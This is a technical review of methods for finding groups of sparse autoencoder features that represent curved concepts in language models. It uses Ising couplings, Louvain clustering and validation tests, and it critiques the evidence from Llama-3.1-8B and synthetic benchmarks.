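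The next table extends the example to wider arcs, assuming that overlapping features have positive couplings and all others have negative ones.

| Arc per feature | Features active at each point | Overlapping pairs | Signed cohesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 35° | 1 or 2 | 12 | −0.64 |
| 90° | 3 | 24 | −0.27 |
| 150° | 5 | 48 | +0.45 |

Shattering thus shades into dilution without a natural boundary.

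In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) saw this kind of tiling in L1 SAEs trained on points from a circle. SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 features spread them around the circle, and adding features slightly lowered the loss. One reason is the sparsity penalty. With four features at right angles, a point on a circle of radius 1 can need a total activation of 1.41, while a single feature pointing straight at it needs only 1.

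When Michaud and colleagues also varied the points' distance from the centre, between 0.5 and 2, the tiling disappeared. The loss stopped improving at about two features per dimension, in both L1 and JumpReLU SAEs. They think the SAEs had learned one feature for the positive direction of each axis and another for the negative, since activations can't be negative. We suggest the tiling disappeared because each feature fires on one side of a straight line, so a threshold that selects a 30-degree arc at radius 1 selects 122 degrees at radius 2 and nothing at radius 0.5. Whether an SAE tiles a concept may therefore depend on how much the concept varies in strength.

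### What the subspace-recovery theorem guarantees

Bhalla and colleagues prove a theorem about when capture is possible. It uses the coherence $\mu$ of an SAE, the largest absolute cosine between any two of its decoder directions. Suppose that:

- the manifold lies in a flat $k$-dimensional space;
- the decoder directions of some $k$ features span exactly that space;
- $\mu < 1/(2k-1)$;
- the SAE's reconstruction error is at most $\lambda$ everywhere on the manifold.

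Then an idealised sparse decoder using the same directions captures the manifold at a precision of order $\lambda$. This decoder is orthogonal matching pursuit, which repeatedly adds the direction that best matches the unexplained part of the activation and then refits all the weights. The coherence condition ensures that it finds the right $k$ features. Any activity it gives to other features is at most a constant times $\lambda$, so dropping that activity has little effect.

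The coherence must be below 1/3 for a circle, 1/5 for a sphere or helix, and 1/7 for a torus in four dimensions. This limit applies to every pair of features in the SAE, including pairs unrelated to the concept. The links that Engels and colleagues used to find circles in Mistral all had cosines of at least 0.5, so an SAE with a single such link fails the condition for every manifold of two or more dimensions.

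Low coherence is geometrically possible, since the theoretical minimum for 32,768 directions in 4,096 dimensions is only about 0.015, but training need not produce it. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) points out that an SAE can contain closely aligned features as long as they don't fire on the same input. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared several conventional designs and found the highest coherence in ReLU SAEs and the lowest in TopK SAEs. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it is poorly understood whether SAEs learn directions from which a unique sparse code can be recovered.

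Even if the condition holds, the theorem doesn't describe the code that a trained encoder produces. An SAE has more directions than dimensions, so many codes give the same reconstruction, and a low reconstruction error doesn't show that the encoder produced the compact one. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that an encoder with one linear step and one nonlinearity can't recover every sparse code. The proof covers the worst case, so such an encoder could still do well on typical activations.

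*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), however, found that SAEs recovered the true codes poorly even in settings where theory guarantees exact recovery. They scored only 0.2 to 0.5, where 1 is perfect, while methods that search for a separate code for each sample recovered the codes almost perfectly. Replacing the SAE's encoder with such a search, while keeping its decoder directions, didn't close the gap, so the learned directions also contributed to the errors.

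The theorem means that if an SAE has suitable directions, an ideal search can use them to capture the manifold. It doesn't guarantee that training will find those directions or that the trained encoder will use them.

### Spanning a circle without negative activations

The theorem's decoder can use negative weights but an SAE can't, so a circle centred on the origin needs at least three SAE features. More generally, *The geometry and classification of positive frames* (2026) restates a classical result by Davis that reaching every point of an $n$-dimensional space with non-negative weights takes at least $n+1$ vectors, and that such a set has at most $2n$ vectors if none are superfluous. Bhalla and colleagues centre every manifold in their synthetic data, so none of those manifolds can meet their definition of capture exactly.

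We derived the following test of the capture signature ourselves. It uses three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart. A point between two of these directions needs only those two features, so exactly two features fire at each point except the three points that lie on a direction. No feature fires when the concept is absent.

No pairwise model can reproduce this exactly. For any three features A, B and C, the Ising model requires

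$$p_{ABC}\;p_A\;p_B\;p_C = p_{\text{none}}\;p_{AB}\;p_{AC}\;p_{BC},$$

where each subscript lists the features that are on while the others are off. The equation holds because every field and coupling contributes equally to both sides. Here the left side is zero, because the features never fire singly or all together, while the right side is positive. The exclusion of the third feature is a three-way dependence.

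If the concept appears on 5,000 of a million tokens, the best-fitting pairwise model predicts:

| Features active | Actual tokens | Pairwise model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 995,000 | 993,505 |
| One | 0 | 4,486 |
| Two | 5,000 | 514 |
| Three | 0 | 1,495 |

All three couplings are nevertheless +1.08, so the cohesion is +1, as predicted for capture. In this case the signs of the couplings are a better guide than the model's predictions, but they depend on the text. If the concept appears on more than 75% of the tokens, all three couplings become negative and the cohesion drops to −1. Text concentrated on the concept helps to establish that rare features exclude each other, but it can also make the features in a compact group look as if they avoid one another.

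An L1 or JumpReLU encoder can't produce this three-feature code. Keeping two features active everywhere on the circle requires each of the three to cover 240 degrees. But a feature in these encoders fires only on one side of a straight boundary. If it is inactive when the concept is absent, the centre of the circle lies on the other side of that boundary, so the feature fires on at most half the circle.

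Four features at right angles reconstruct the circle exactly, with each firing on half of it and two active at almost every point. The number of features also matches the two per dimension that Michaud and colleagues found. Neighbouring features fire together and opposite ones exclude each other, which gives four positive couplings, two negative ones and a cohesion of +0.33. Any $\tau$ above 1/3 would therefore rule out calling this capture, even though the four features span the circle compactly. An analyst should look at how the signs of the couplings are arranged as well as at their average.

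### Finding groups with the Louvain algorithm

To find groups without knowing the concepts in advance, Bhalla and colleagues take the absolute value of every coupling and apply the Louvain algorithm. This algorithm looks for the division into groups with the highest modularity:

$$Q=\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{\substack{i,j\text{ in the}\\ \text{same group}}}\left(|J_{ij}|-\gamma\,\frac{w_iw_j}{2m}\right),\qquad w_i=\sum_j|J_{ij}|,\qquad 2m=\sum_iw_i.$$

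Modularity $Q$ compares the strength of the links inside groups with the strength expected if each feature kept its total $w_i$ but formed links at random. The resolution $\gamma$ sets the weight of this expectation, and higher values favour smaller groups. The algorithm starts with every feature in its own group. It moves features one at a time to the neighbouring group that raises $Q$ most, then treats each group as a single node and repeats until no move raises $Q$.

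The best resolution depends on the size of the network. Merging two groups raises $Q$ if the total link strength between them exceeds $\gamma W_aW_b/2m$, where $W_a$ and $W_b$ are the sums of $w_i$ in each group. Suppose the whole network consists of groups like the seven weekday features, with couplings of size 1 inside each group. At $\gamma=1$, two groups merge if the links between them total more than 0.57 in an SAE with 512 features, but only 0.009 in one with 32,768. In the larger SAE, a single spurious coupling of 0.01 could therefore join two unrelated concepts.

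Raising $\gamma$ prevents this but can cut a long curve into pieces if its features are linked only to their neighbours. Bhalla and colleagues do not report the $\gamma$ they used, so anyone repeating the procedure should try several values and prefer groups that persist across them.

Absolute values are necessary because negative couplings link the features in a shattered group, and maximising modularity with the signs kept would put those features in different groups. But without the signs, the algorithm can't distinguish exclusion within a concept from exclusion between concepts. Suppose two concepts never occur in the same text, and three features capture each one. If the couplings are +1 within each concept and −1 between them, all 15 absolute values are the same, and Louvain puts all six features in one group. The group's cohesion is −0.2, which suggests dilution. Restoring the signs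 after clustering reveals two blocks, with positive couplings inside each and negative couplings between them.

Taking absolute values also stops errors from cancelling. If the fit leaves small couplings, 32,767 of them with an average size of 0.001 add up to about 33, while the six real couplings of a weekday feature add up to 6. Removing weak couplings before clustering is therefore safer.

One can measure how separate a group is by dividing the average absolute coupling within it by the average between its members and all other features. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, used this ratio when adapting the method to attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. In the clearest group, five heads in OLMo 1B, the averages were 0.336 and 0.058, a ratio of 5.8. All ten couplings within the group were positive, which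 Xu likens to capture. Xu counted each head as active on exactly half the examples, so these figures aren't benchmarks for SAE features.

Bhalla and colleagues state that capture and shattering produce well-defined communities in the absolute couplings, while dilution does not. This is a serious limitation, since they place the SAEs they trained on Llama in the diluted regime. One likely cause is that features that respond to several concepts link groups that should be separate. Another is that when several redundant features fire together, each adds little to what the others already predict, so their individual couplings can be weak. Mixed signs can't be the whole explanation, because taking absolute values removes them.

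### From a group to a shape

Bhalla and colleagues therefore also check a group by applying principal component analysis to its features' activations and looking for a spectral gap, a sharp drop in variance after the first few components. A drop after the second component, for instance, suggests that the group's activity is mostly two-dimensional.

We tested this check on the circle, using only tokens on which the concept is present. With three features at 120 degrees, the components have variances of 0.33, 0.33 and 0.03, with a clear gap after the second. With twelve non-overlapping features of equal strength, eleven components have the same variance, with no gap before the twelfth. With arcs of 90 degrees, the components come in pairs whose relative variances are about 1, 0.68, 0.34 and 0.12. The check therefore works for the compact group but misses the circle in the shattered and diluted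 groups, although the authors say it is needed for diluted groups.

The check treats each feature's activation as a separate axis, even when the decoder directions all lie in one plane. Multiplying the activations by their decoder directions before the analysis solves this problem. In all three examples, only two components then have any variance.

The last step is to plot the shape. If the rows of $D_G$ are the group's decoder directions and $x$ is a row vector, the projection of an activation onto their span is

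$$x_G=xD_G^\top(D_GD_G^\top)^{-1}D_G.$$

The inverse exists only if no direction is a linear combination of the others, so a redundant group such as the twelve features needs a pseudoinverse. The analyst projects many activations in this way and plots their leading principal components.

Bhalla and colleagues compared this projection with plotting the partial reconstructions and plotting the feature activations themselves. With three features each for days and colours, the projection preserved the continuous shape best. It has an advantage when a manifold is split among many features, because it uses the full activation even where the chosen features are inactive. In the twelve-feature circle, any two features that aren't opposite each other span the whole plane, so a group missing most of its features can still show the complete ring.

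The projection also retains any unrelated activity in the activation that lies within the span, and larger groups retain more of it. Plotting only tokens on which at least one of the group's features fires removes much of this activity, but can leave gaps where the group is missing a feature.

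## Checking that a recovered group is real

The Louvain algorithm divides any table of couplings into groups, even a table fitted to noise. A projection can also show a complete ring when the group is missing most of the ring's features. An analyst therefore needs other evidence that a group is real. The main tests, from weakest to strongest, are:

| Test | What passing it shows |
|---|---|
| Artificial data with known shapes | the method can find groups under ideal conditions |
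| Known concepts in a real model | the method can separate a few concepts chosen in advance |
| Nulls, held-out text and document splits | the dependence within this group is not sampling noise |
| Matching across SAEs | the group does not depend on one training run |
| Interventions | the model uses what the group represents |

Artificial data and known concepts test the method, while the other tests apply to a particular group.

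### Artificial data with known shapes

Bhalla and colleagues tested their method on artificial activations made from eight kinds of shape:

| Shape | Intrinsic dimension | Embedding dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Line segment | 1 | 1 |
| Circle | 1 | 2 |
| Flat disk | 2 | 2 |
| Helix | 1 | 3 |
| Sphere | 2 | 3 |
| Möbius strip | 2 | 3 |
| Swiss roll (a rolled-up sheet) | 2 | 3 |
| Torus | 2 | 4 |

They made six variants of each kind, such as circles with different radii, for a total of 48 shapes. They gave each shape its own randomly oriented subspace of a 128-dimensional space and rescaled all the shapes to the same average size. Each sample is the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen shapes, plus a tiny amount of noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 features on two million samples and evaluated them on another million. Each SAE allowed a different number of active features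 per sample: 3, 4, 6, 8, 10, 14, 16, 20 or 25.

The benchmark doesn't meet the paper's condition for superposition, which is that the manifolds' embedding dimensions add up to more than the dimension of the space. A set with one shape of each kind takes up 21 dimensions, so all 48 shapes take up 126, just below the 128 available. In principle, a fixed linear readout could therefore separate all 48 shapes almost perfectly without relying on sparsity. No such readout exists for a language model whose concepts need more dimensions than its activations have.

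To measure capture, Bhalla and colleagues use a score called restricted $R^2$. For each shape, they take the samples that contain it and choose $n$ features one at a time. At each step they pick the decoder direction that explains the most remaining variance in the shape's true contribution $m$, then remove the part of the remainder that lies along that direction. They then decode the SAE's activations for these $n$ features alone to get an estimate $\hat m^{(n)}$, and calculate

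$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum\|m-\hat m^{(n)}\|^2}{\sum\|m-\bar m\|^2},$$

where $\bar m$ is the average contribution and the sums run over the samples. A score near 1 when $n$ equals the embedding dimension would indicate capture. The score peaks at a budget near 4 and falls on either side, although they tested only one budget below 4.

The score has an upper limit that Bhalla and colleagues don't mention. The shapes are centred on the origin and activations can't be negative, so one feature can reconstruct only half of a line segment and scores at most 0.5. On a circle, two perpendicular features score at most 0.5, and no pair of features can reach 0.75.

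Their method of choosing features can also miss a compact group. Each step removes all the variance along the chosen direction, on both sides of the origin, so a feature pointing the opposite way no longer seems to explain anything. Suppose four features at right angles represent a circle, as in the earlier example. Once the search has chosen two perpendicular features, no variance remains for the other two to explain, and the score can stay at 0.5 even though all four together reconstruct the circle perfectly. A low restricted $R^2$ therefore doesn't rule out a compact group, including in Llama, where Bhalla and colleagues use the same score.

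For each shape, they also measured how many features fire on at least 10% of its points and how widely each feature's firings spread over it. From these measurements, they conclude that an SAE moves from shattering through capture to dilution as its budget grows.

The Ising couplings form the cleanest blocks, each matching one shape, at budgets of about 8 to 16 rather than at 4. The embedding dimensions may explain this, since they average 2.6 and representing four shapes at once therefore takes about 10.5 active features. A budget of 4 allows about one active feature per shape, so features that belong to the same shape mostly can't be active together. Although restricted $R^2$ peaks at a budget of 4, the result is closer to shattering than to capture.

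Bhalla and colleagues show that decoding from the recovered groups reproduces the shapes. They judge both this and the match between blocks and shapes by looking at plots, and they do not report how many features end up in the right group.

The benchmark also doesn't test the main problem the Ising model is supposed to solve, which is telling apart separate concepts that tend to occur together, such as hospitals and nurses. They draw the four shapes in each sample at random without repeats, so any two shapes appear together 23% less often than chance. Simple co-activation might find the same groups, but they don't report trying it on these data. The samples are also independent, and each shape appears in one sample in twelve, so the benchmark doesn't test how well the fit works with the shortage of data that rare features cause in text.

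### Known concepts in a real model

Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of association in Llama, using three known concepts (colours, days and temperature). They took the top three features for each concept from a supervised search and plotted the similarities among all nine as a grid. A good measure should give high values to the 9 pairs within a concept and low values to the 27 pairs that mix concepts. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation separated the concepts most clearly. Decoder cosine and the Pearson correlation of activation strengths did not separate them, and Bhalla and colleagues did not say how well pointwise mutual information worked.

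They judged the grids by eye, and even a perfect result on nine features would be limited evidence. There are 280 ways to divide nine features into three groups of three. If a measure ranked every within-concept pair above every mixed pair, the probability of this happening by chance would be at most 1 in 280. Such a result is good evidence that the measure carries some information about the concepts, but it can't show which of two successful measures is better. Conditional co-activation, which takes only two counts to calculate, did about as well as the Ising model, so the comparison gives no reason to prefer the Ising model.

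Using the top three features for a concept probably made the test easier too, because they are likely to respond to large parts of the concept's range and so fire together. Features that cover small, separate parts of that range would be harder to group, especially with conditional co-activation, which is close to zero both for rare features that exclude each other and for rare features that are unrelated.

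A more informative test would include dozens of concepts, some of which often occur together, and features with similar firing rates. It would also produce a number, such as the probability that a random within-concept pair scores higher than a random mixed pair.

### Nulls and held-out text

An analyst can find out how strong a coupling noise alone can produce by breaking the alignment between features and refitting the model. Tkačik and colleagues did something similar for the retina by comparing measured covariances with those from shuffled data. But shuffling individual tokens is too lenient a test for text because many features fire in runs.

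Suppose two unrelated features each fire on 10,000 of a million tokens, always in runs of ten. We would expect them to coincide on 100 tokens. If we shuffle the tokens, the number of coincidences has a standard deviation of about 10, so 150 coincidences would look like overwhelming evidence of a link. If we keep the runs intact, the standard deviation is about 26, and 150 coincidences are less than two standard deviations above chance.

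A better null shifts each feature's whole sequence of firings by a different random number of tokens. This preserves the feature's firing rate and its runs. The size of the shift determines what the null tests:

- Shifting across the whole corpus removes every link between features, including the effect of shared topics. A coupling that exceeds this null may still exist only because two features fire in the same documents.
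- Shifting within each document preserves how often each feature fires there. A coupling that exceeds this null reflects how the firings line up token by token, as with the "Monday" and "Tuesday" features discussed earlier.

Neither version preserves the fixed number of active features in a TopK SAE. To preserve it, the analyst can repeatedly swap firings between pairs of tokens so that each token's number of active features and each feature's firing rate stay the same, though this breaks up the runs.

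The analyst should also run the Louvain algorithm on the shifted null data. If the real data yield 50 tight groups and the null data yield 40, most of the 50 are probably noise.

Held-out text provides a different check, on whether the fitted couplings predict anything. For feature $i$, the average gain in log-likelihood over a model of independent features is

$$G_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[\ln P\big(s_i^{(n)}\mid s_{\setminus i}^{(n)}\big)-\ln P_0\big(s_i^{(n)}\big)\Big],$$

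where the $N$ tokens come from documents that the analyst didn't use for the fit, and $P_0$ uses only the feature's firing rate. A positive gain means that knowing the other features helps.

The total gain is a poor measure of exclusion between rare features because a few attracted pairs can dominate the sum. In the earlier example, knowing whether one feature fires raises the log-likelihood of the other by about 4,480 per million tokens for the attracted pair, but by only 81 for the exclusive pair. Both gains are strong evidence of dependence if tokens are independent. It is better to calculate the gain separately for each group and compare it with the variation between documents.

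If the fit includes every feature of a TopK SAE, a large gain can also come from the fixed number of active features alone. Comparing the fit with a model that has one shared coupling for all pairs avoids this, because the shared coupling already accounts for the fixed number.

### Predicting what the fit did not use

Tkačik and colleagues tested their retina model on the correlations among triplets of cells and the number of cells active at once, neither of which they had used to fit it. An analyst can test a model of a group of features in the same way, by simulating activation patterns from the fitted model and comparing these statistics with the data. In a TopK SAE the total number of active features is fixed, so the informative count is the number active within the group.

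A good match shows that pairwise couplings describe the group adequately, but a poor match doesn't show that the group is false. For example, the best pairwise model was a very poor fit for the earlier three-feature code for a circle, even though that code is compact.

The retina study also checked its model against something outside the recordings, the film shown to the retina. The fitted model for 40 cells had four stable patterns besides complete silence. A pattern is stable if changing the state of any single cell produces a less probable pattern. Tkačik and colleagues assigned every recorded pattern to one of these stable patterns without using any information about the film. They found that the same stable patterns recurred at the same moments of the film across repeated showings.

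An equivalent test for a temperature group would be to find the group in general text, then check whether its activity follows the temperature described in new sentences. Passing this test would be stronger evidence than a good fit, because the temperatures come from the sentences rather than from the SAE.

### Splitting documents and controlling false discoveries

Psychologists who fit networks to questionnaires often refit them after leaving out some respondents, to see whether the main results hold. For text, the unit to leave out is the document. An analyst can divide the documents into two halves, run the whole procedure on each, and measure how much the groups from the two halves overlap in membership. Refitting only the couplings isn't enough, because the grouping step can also be unstable.

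*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov et al., 2026) tests how well resampling whole documents measures uncertainty when comparing SAEs. In one simulation, the 95% intervals contained the true values 94.5–95.5% of the time. Coverage fell well below 95% in a second simulation, where a few rare documents had a large effect on the estimates. Features that fire in only a handful of documents carry the same risk, so an analyst should report how many documents, as well as how many tokens, support each group.

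A large SAE also has so many pairs of features that some will pass any single test by chance. The knockoff method is one way to limit the share of false discoveries. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applies it to individual SAE features. Enkhbayar searched the 512 most active features at layer 3 of Pythia-70M, a small language model, for those that help predict whether a film review is positive or negative, using 4,096 labelled sentences.

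The method creates a fake copy, or knockoff, of every feature. The copies have the same correlations as the originals but carry no additional information about the label. A penalised logistic regression then uses both sets to predict the label, and each feature gets a score

$$W_j=|\beta_j|-|\tilde\beta_j|,$$

where $\beta_j$ is the weight of the original and $\tilde\beta_j$ the weight of its copy. A useless feature is as likely to score below zero as above it. The number of strongly negative scores therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are false. With a target of at most 10% false discoveries on average, Enkhbayar selected 129 of the 512 features.

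The copies in Enkhbayar's study come from a Gaussian model, which fits sparse, non-negative activations poorly, so the 10% limit is only approximate. Enkhbayar also interprets the most negative scores as signs of misleading features, which calls for caution because the method uses negative scores to measure noise.

To use knockoffs for couplings, an analyst could treat one feature's firing as the label and the other features as the inputs, then repeat this for every feature. But limiting false discoveries to 10% in each of 512 regressions doesn't guarantee the same limit over the whole table. A simpler estimate of the share of false discoveries, which needs no Gaussian model, is the number of couplings above a threshold in the time-shifted data divided by the number above it in the real data.

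### Matching groups across SAEs

A group can pass every test on new text and still reflect how one SAE divided the activation space. We can check for this by training more SAEs and looking for the same group, but this is difficult because individual features often don't correspond across SAEs. Suvorikova and colleagues cite Paulo and Belrose (2025), who found that SAEs trained the same way on the same data learn different features.

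Bhalla and colleagues compared SAEs of different designs using optimal transport, which matches the features of one SAE to those of another so that the total dissimilarity between matched features is as small as possible. They found weak agreement between decoder directions and only slightly stronger agreement between activations on random text. Agreement was strong when they used only activations on points from a known manifold. They concluded that different SAEs preserve the same geometry even though their features differ.

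This conclusion is plausible, but it doesn't show that the SAEs contain the same groups. The points on each manifold come from prompts that differ mainly in one value, such as the temperature. Any SAE that reconstructs these activations well must have a code that changes with that value, so some agreement between SAEs is almost inevitable. A useful control would be to repeat the comparison on prompts that are just as similar to one another but don't vary along a known concept. Bhalla and colleagues don't report whether the groups they recover from one SAE match those from another.

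Suvorikova and colleagues developed a version of optimal transport that could test this directly. They make the size of each pile proportional to the feature's average squared activation, which they call its energy. They then measure the similarity of two features by their activations on the same tokens. If $I$ is a group in one SAE and $J$ a group in another, the share of the first group's material that goes to the second is

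$$\theta_{I,J}=\frac{P(I\times J)}{a(I)},$$

where $P(I\times J)$ is the amount moved from $I$ to $J$ and $a(I)$ is the total in $I$.

This allows for feature splitting. Suppose one SAE has a single weekday feature and another has seven features that divide its firings equally. Each of the seven has a similarity of only 0.38 to the single feature, so matching features one to one would suggest a poor correspondence. But if only these eight features are involved, all the material from the single feature goes to the seven. In a full SAE, other features compete for the same material, and all of each feature's material must be assigned somewhere. An analyst should therefore compare $\theta$ for a recovered group with its value for random groups of similar energy.

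Even a close match can be one-sided. Two features from different SAEs of a tiny model trained on children's stories both fired mainly on "mom", "dad" and "my". About 99% of the first feature's material went to the second, but that material made up only 55% of the second feature's total, so the second feature apparently also covered something the first didn't.

The study also shows why resampling documents can't replace training more SAEs. In the same tiny model, Suvorikova and colleagues measured how much more five SAEs disagreed on stories about families than on stories about animals. The standard error of this difference was 0.0018 from the choice of documents and 0.0038 from the SAEs' random starting values, so resampling documents alone would have missed most of the uncertainty.

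Disagreement was highest, relative to energy, among the weakest features. In three larger models, including GPT-2 Small, the weakest features, which together had about 10% of the energy, accounted for 28–40% of the total disagreement. The strongest features, which together had half the energy, accounted for 16–29%. Groups that represent rare concepts are therefore likely to be the hardest to reproduce, so failing to find one in a second SAE is weaker evidence against it.

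### Intervening on a group

None of these tests shows that the model uses what a group represents. In a summary of the work, Goodfire claims "clear success" for its pipeline, but the evidence it gives for the recovered groups is how their plots look. The steering experiment by Bhalla and colleagues doesn't show that the model uses the groups either, because they moved along centroids of the raw activations and didn't use recovered groups of features.

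The closest precedent is Engels and colleagues' weekday intervention in Mistral, which used a cluster formed from decoder cosines. A similar test would work for a group found from couplings:

1. Project activations onto the span of the group's decoder directions, and find the average position for each value of the concept. Use text that played no part in finding the group.
2. Fit a curve through these positions and move an activation along it, leaving everything outside the span unchanged.
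3. Record whether the model's output passes through the concept's values in order.
4. Repeat the test with moves of the same size in the span of a random group that has the same number of features and fires about as often.
5. Measure the effect on unrelated concepts.

Passing this test would show that the span contains information the model uses, but not that every member belongs in the group, since a few good features may be enough to span the curve. Removing one feature at a time and repeating the test would reveal members that make no difference.

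Building groups directly from causal effects, by joining features whose removal changes the output in similar ways, would miss shattered groups. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that, if the output responds linearly to the activation, two features' effects can't be more similar than their activations. They compare effects token by token, so two weekday features that never fire together have a similarity of zero, even if the model needs both to represent the days.

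Measuring the effect on unrelated concepts is important because statistical tests don't predict it well. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B activations, using sentences from an artificial grammar that let them control four concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. By the usual correlational measures, the SAEs separated the concepts well. Most features responded to only one concept, although each concept was spread over many features, and a simple classifier needed at least ten of them before more features made little difference.

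For each concept, they then steered the model by setting the feature with the strongest estimated effect to five times its highest activation in training. They defined selectivity as the size of the intended change divided by the sum of the changes in all the other concepts. Across three SAE designs trained on nearly uncorrelated concepts, average selectivity was only 0.25–0.33, meaning the unintended changes together were roughly three to four times as large as the intended one. A few concepts scored much higher, up to 1.21.

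When Mueller and colleagues steered with two features at once, the result was almost exactly the sum of the two separate effects, with an $R^2$ between 0.93 and 1.00. The joint effect defined at the start of this report was therefore close to zero, even though each feature changed several concepts. A lack of interaction between two features doesn't mean that either affects only one concept.

Part of the interference may come from such a strong push, which can take activations outside their normal range. The experiment also used single features and concepts with separate categories, so it doesn't show how selective a whole group would be on a continuous concept. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that steering with one feature fails because it pushes the activation off the manifold. If they are right, moving along the curve within a group's span should cause fewer side effects than pushing any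 one of its features. Measuring the selectivity of both methods would test this.

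## What has been found in language models so far

The most detailed evidence about groups of features in a language model comes from Bhalla and colleagues, who studied layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. They measured how SAEs divide up known concepts, then searched for groups of features without using labels.

### The SAEs and the concepts

They trained SAEs of five designs. Four were the L1, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK designs described earlier. The fifth, the Matryoshka SAE, nests small sets of features inside larger ones so that it learns both broad and specific concepts. Each SAE had 32,768 or 65,536 features. In every design except L1, the target was 64, 128 or 256 active features per token.

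The paper sets a cut-off of 85% of variance explained. Nine of the 25 SAEs it lists fall short, at 84.1% to 84.9%, but the difference is too small to matter much. The L1 results are harder to interpret. The L1 SAE with 65,536 features and the strongest sparsity penalty explained 96.1% of the variance, more than any other SAE, although a stronger penalty should normally make reconstruction worse. This SAE may be much less sparse than the rest, but the paper doesn't report how many features the L1 SAEs activate per token.

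The team tested nine concepts: days, years, colours, temperatures, people's ages, locations, and the formality, length and political bias of a sentence.

### How many features a concept takes

For each concept, Bhalla and colleagues calculated restricted $R^2$, the score they had used on artificial data. As they allowed more features, the score kept rising until the number of features was well past the concept's embedding dimension, then levelled off. In plots of the reconstructions, each added feature covered another part of the curve with a roughly straight piece. They conclude that current SAEs are in the diluted regime.

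Part of the excess is unavoidable, since even a compact code for a centred circle needs three or four features. The templates may add more features. The researchers knew each shape's exact contribution to the activation in the artificial data, but nobody knows this for Llama, and the paper doesn't say what they used instead. If they used the whole activation, the chosen features also had to explain everything else that varied between prompts. For example, the 420 weekday prompts combine seven days with many times of day, so some of the extra features may represent the time.

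The reported curve is also an average over all concepts and SAE designs, so it could hide a concept that one design captures well. It doesn't show whether larger budgets of active features push SAEs towards dilution in a language model, as they did in the artificial data. Plotting the three budgets separately would test this important prediction.

Bhalla and colleagues cite mixed coupling signs as further evidence of dilution, but they don't report the signed cohesion of any group in Llama.

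### Tuning curves for years and regions for weekdays

In neuroscience, a tuning curve shows how strongly a unit responds to each value of a variable. Bhalla and colleagues plotted tuning curves for the top ten features of each SAE on 199 different years. Most SAEs had some features that carried information about the decade and others that fired on years ending in a particular digit.

The last-digit features may be a result of tokenization. Llama 3's tokenizer splits long numbers into groups of up to three digits, so "1987" becomes "198" followed by "7". The researchers recorded the activation at the last token, so a feature that fires on 1967, 1977 and 1987 may detect the token "7" rather than a position on a curve of years. One could test this by checking whether the feature also fires on the "7" in "1987 kilometres".

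Even if these features represent years, the pattern doesn't fit any of the three regimes well. Ten features for the last digit and 20 for the decade could identify 200 years with only two features active at a time, much as ordinary numerals do. If the digit features exclude one another, the decade features exclude one another, and every digit feature attracts every decade feature, we calculate 200 positive couplings and 235 negative ones, for a signed cohesion of −0.08. This group is diluted by the paper's definition, even though the code is orderly and has no redundancy.

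For colours and sentence length, the tuning curves showed what the researchers call mixed selectivity, meaning that a feature responds to more than one value or concept. This is a bigger problem for grouping, because a feature that takes part in several concepts links them.

To study weekdays, they sampled points from the three-dimensional space in which the weekday activations vary most. They ran each point through an SAE and coloured it by the feature it activated most strongly. Each day had its own region. The boundaries between regions followed angles in TopK SAEs and straight lines in L1 SAEs, as the analysis by Hindupur and colleagues would predict.

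The weekday plots aren't enough to establish shattering, although they look like it. Colouring each point by its strongest feature always produces separate regions, even if several features are active everywhere. Many of the sampled points also lie between the days, where Gupta and colleagues found few activations in ordinary text.

### Groups found without labels

Bhalla and colleagues then applied the Ising model and the grouping procedure to a BatchTopK SAE with 32,768 features. Temperature, colour and political bias each appeared as a separate group. The search also produced a group they hadn't been looking for, which tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text.

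This is good evidence that the method can find meaningful groups in a language model, but it doesn't show how often the method does so. The paper doesn't report how many groups the algorithm produced, how large they were, how many the researchers examined or how many failed the check for low-dimensional structure. If the groups averaged 20 features, there would be about 1,600 of them, and a few would probably look striking by chance. Engels and colleagues did report how many clusters they inspected.

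The paper doesn't report whether the search recovered the other six known concepts. Weekdays are missing from the reported results, even though the Ising couplings had separated weekday features from colour and temperature features in the supervised comparison. The fit may have used too little text to link such rare features.

The group for scientific uncertainty also needs further testing. Sentences about large errors may come from different fields than sentences about small ones, or use different vocabulary. One could change only the stated margin of error in a single sentence, from 1% to 50%, and see whether the activation moves along the curve in order. The paper reports no such test and no steering experiment for this group.

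The researchers themselves describe recovering groups from a trained SAE as "possible but unreliable", because features with mixed selectivity obscure the pattern of co-activation.

### Whether curved concepts explain known problems with SAEs

Bhalla and colleagues argue that manifolds help explain three problems other researchers had already documented: SAEs trained separately learn different features, steering with a single feature often works badly, and the labels people give to features can be misleading.

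Their explanation for the instability is that many sets of features can cover the same curve equally well. On an evenly populated circle, for example, rotating all the features by the same angle would not make the reconstruction worse. Different starting values could then lead to different but equally valid features.

This probably contributes, but SAEs can learn the wrong features without any curves, as Plascencia's did. Rarity also matters, and Suvorikova and colleagues found that the weakest features accounted for far more than their share of the disagreement between SAEs. The explanations lead to different predictions. If curvature is the main cause, features for hue should vary more between training runs than equally common features for discrete concepts. Weekday features should also be fairly stable if the days form seven clusters, because the clusters determine where each feature belongs.

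They argue that steering with a single feature moves the activation off the manifold, because the feature points along one patch of a curve. The comparison by Wurgaft and colleagues supports this, but it used straight lines between average activations rather than SAE feature directions.

Other evidence suggests that curvature is only part of the problem. Mueller and colleagues found large side effects when they steered concepts with separate categories, such as tense and voice. In AxBench, a benchmark that Bhalla and colleagues cite, simple baselines outperformed SAEs. Some of those baselines also push activations in one fixed direction, so moving in a straight line can't be the only reason SAE features did poorly. SAEs may also learn directions that are good for detecting a concept but not for changing the model's behaviour.

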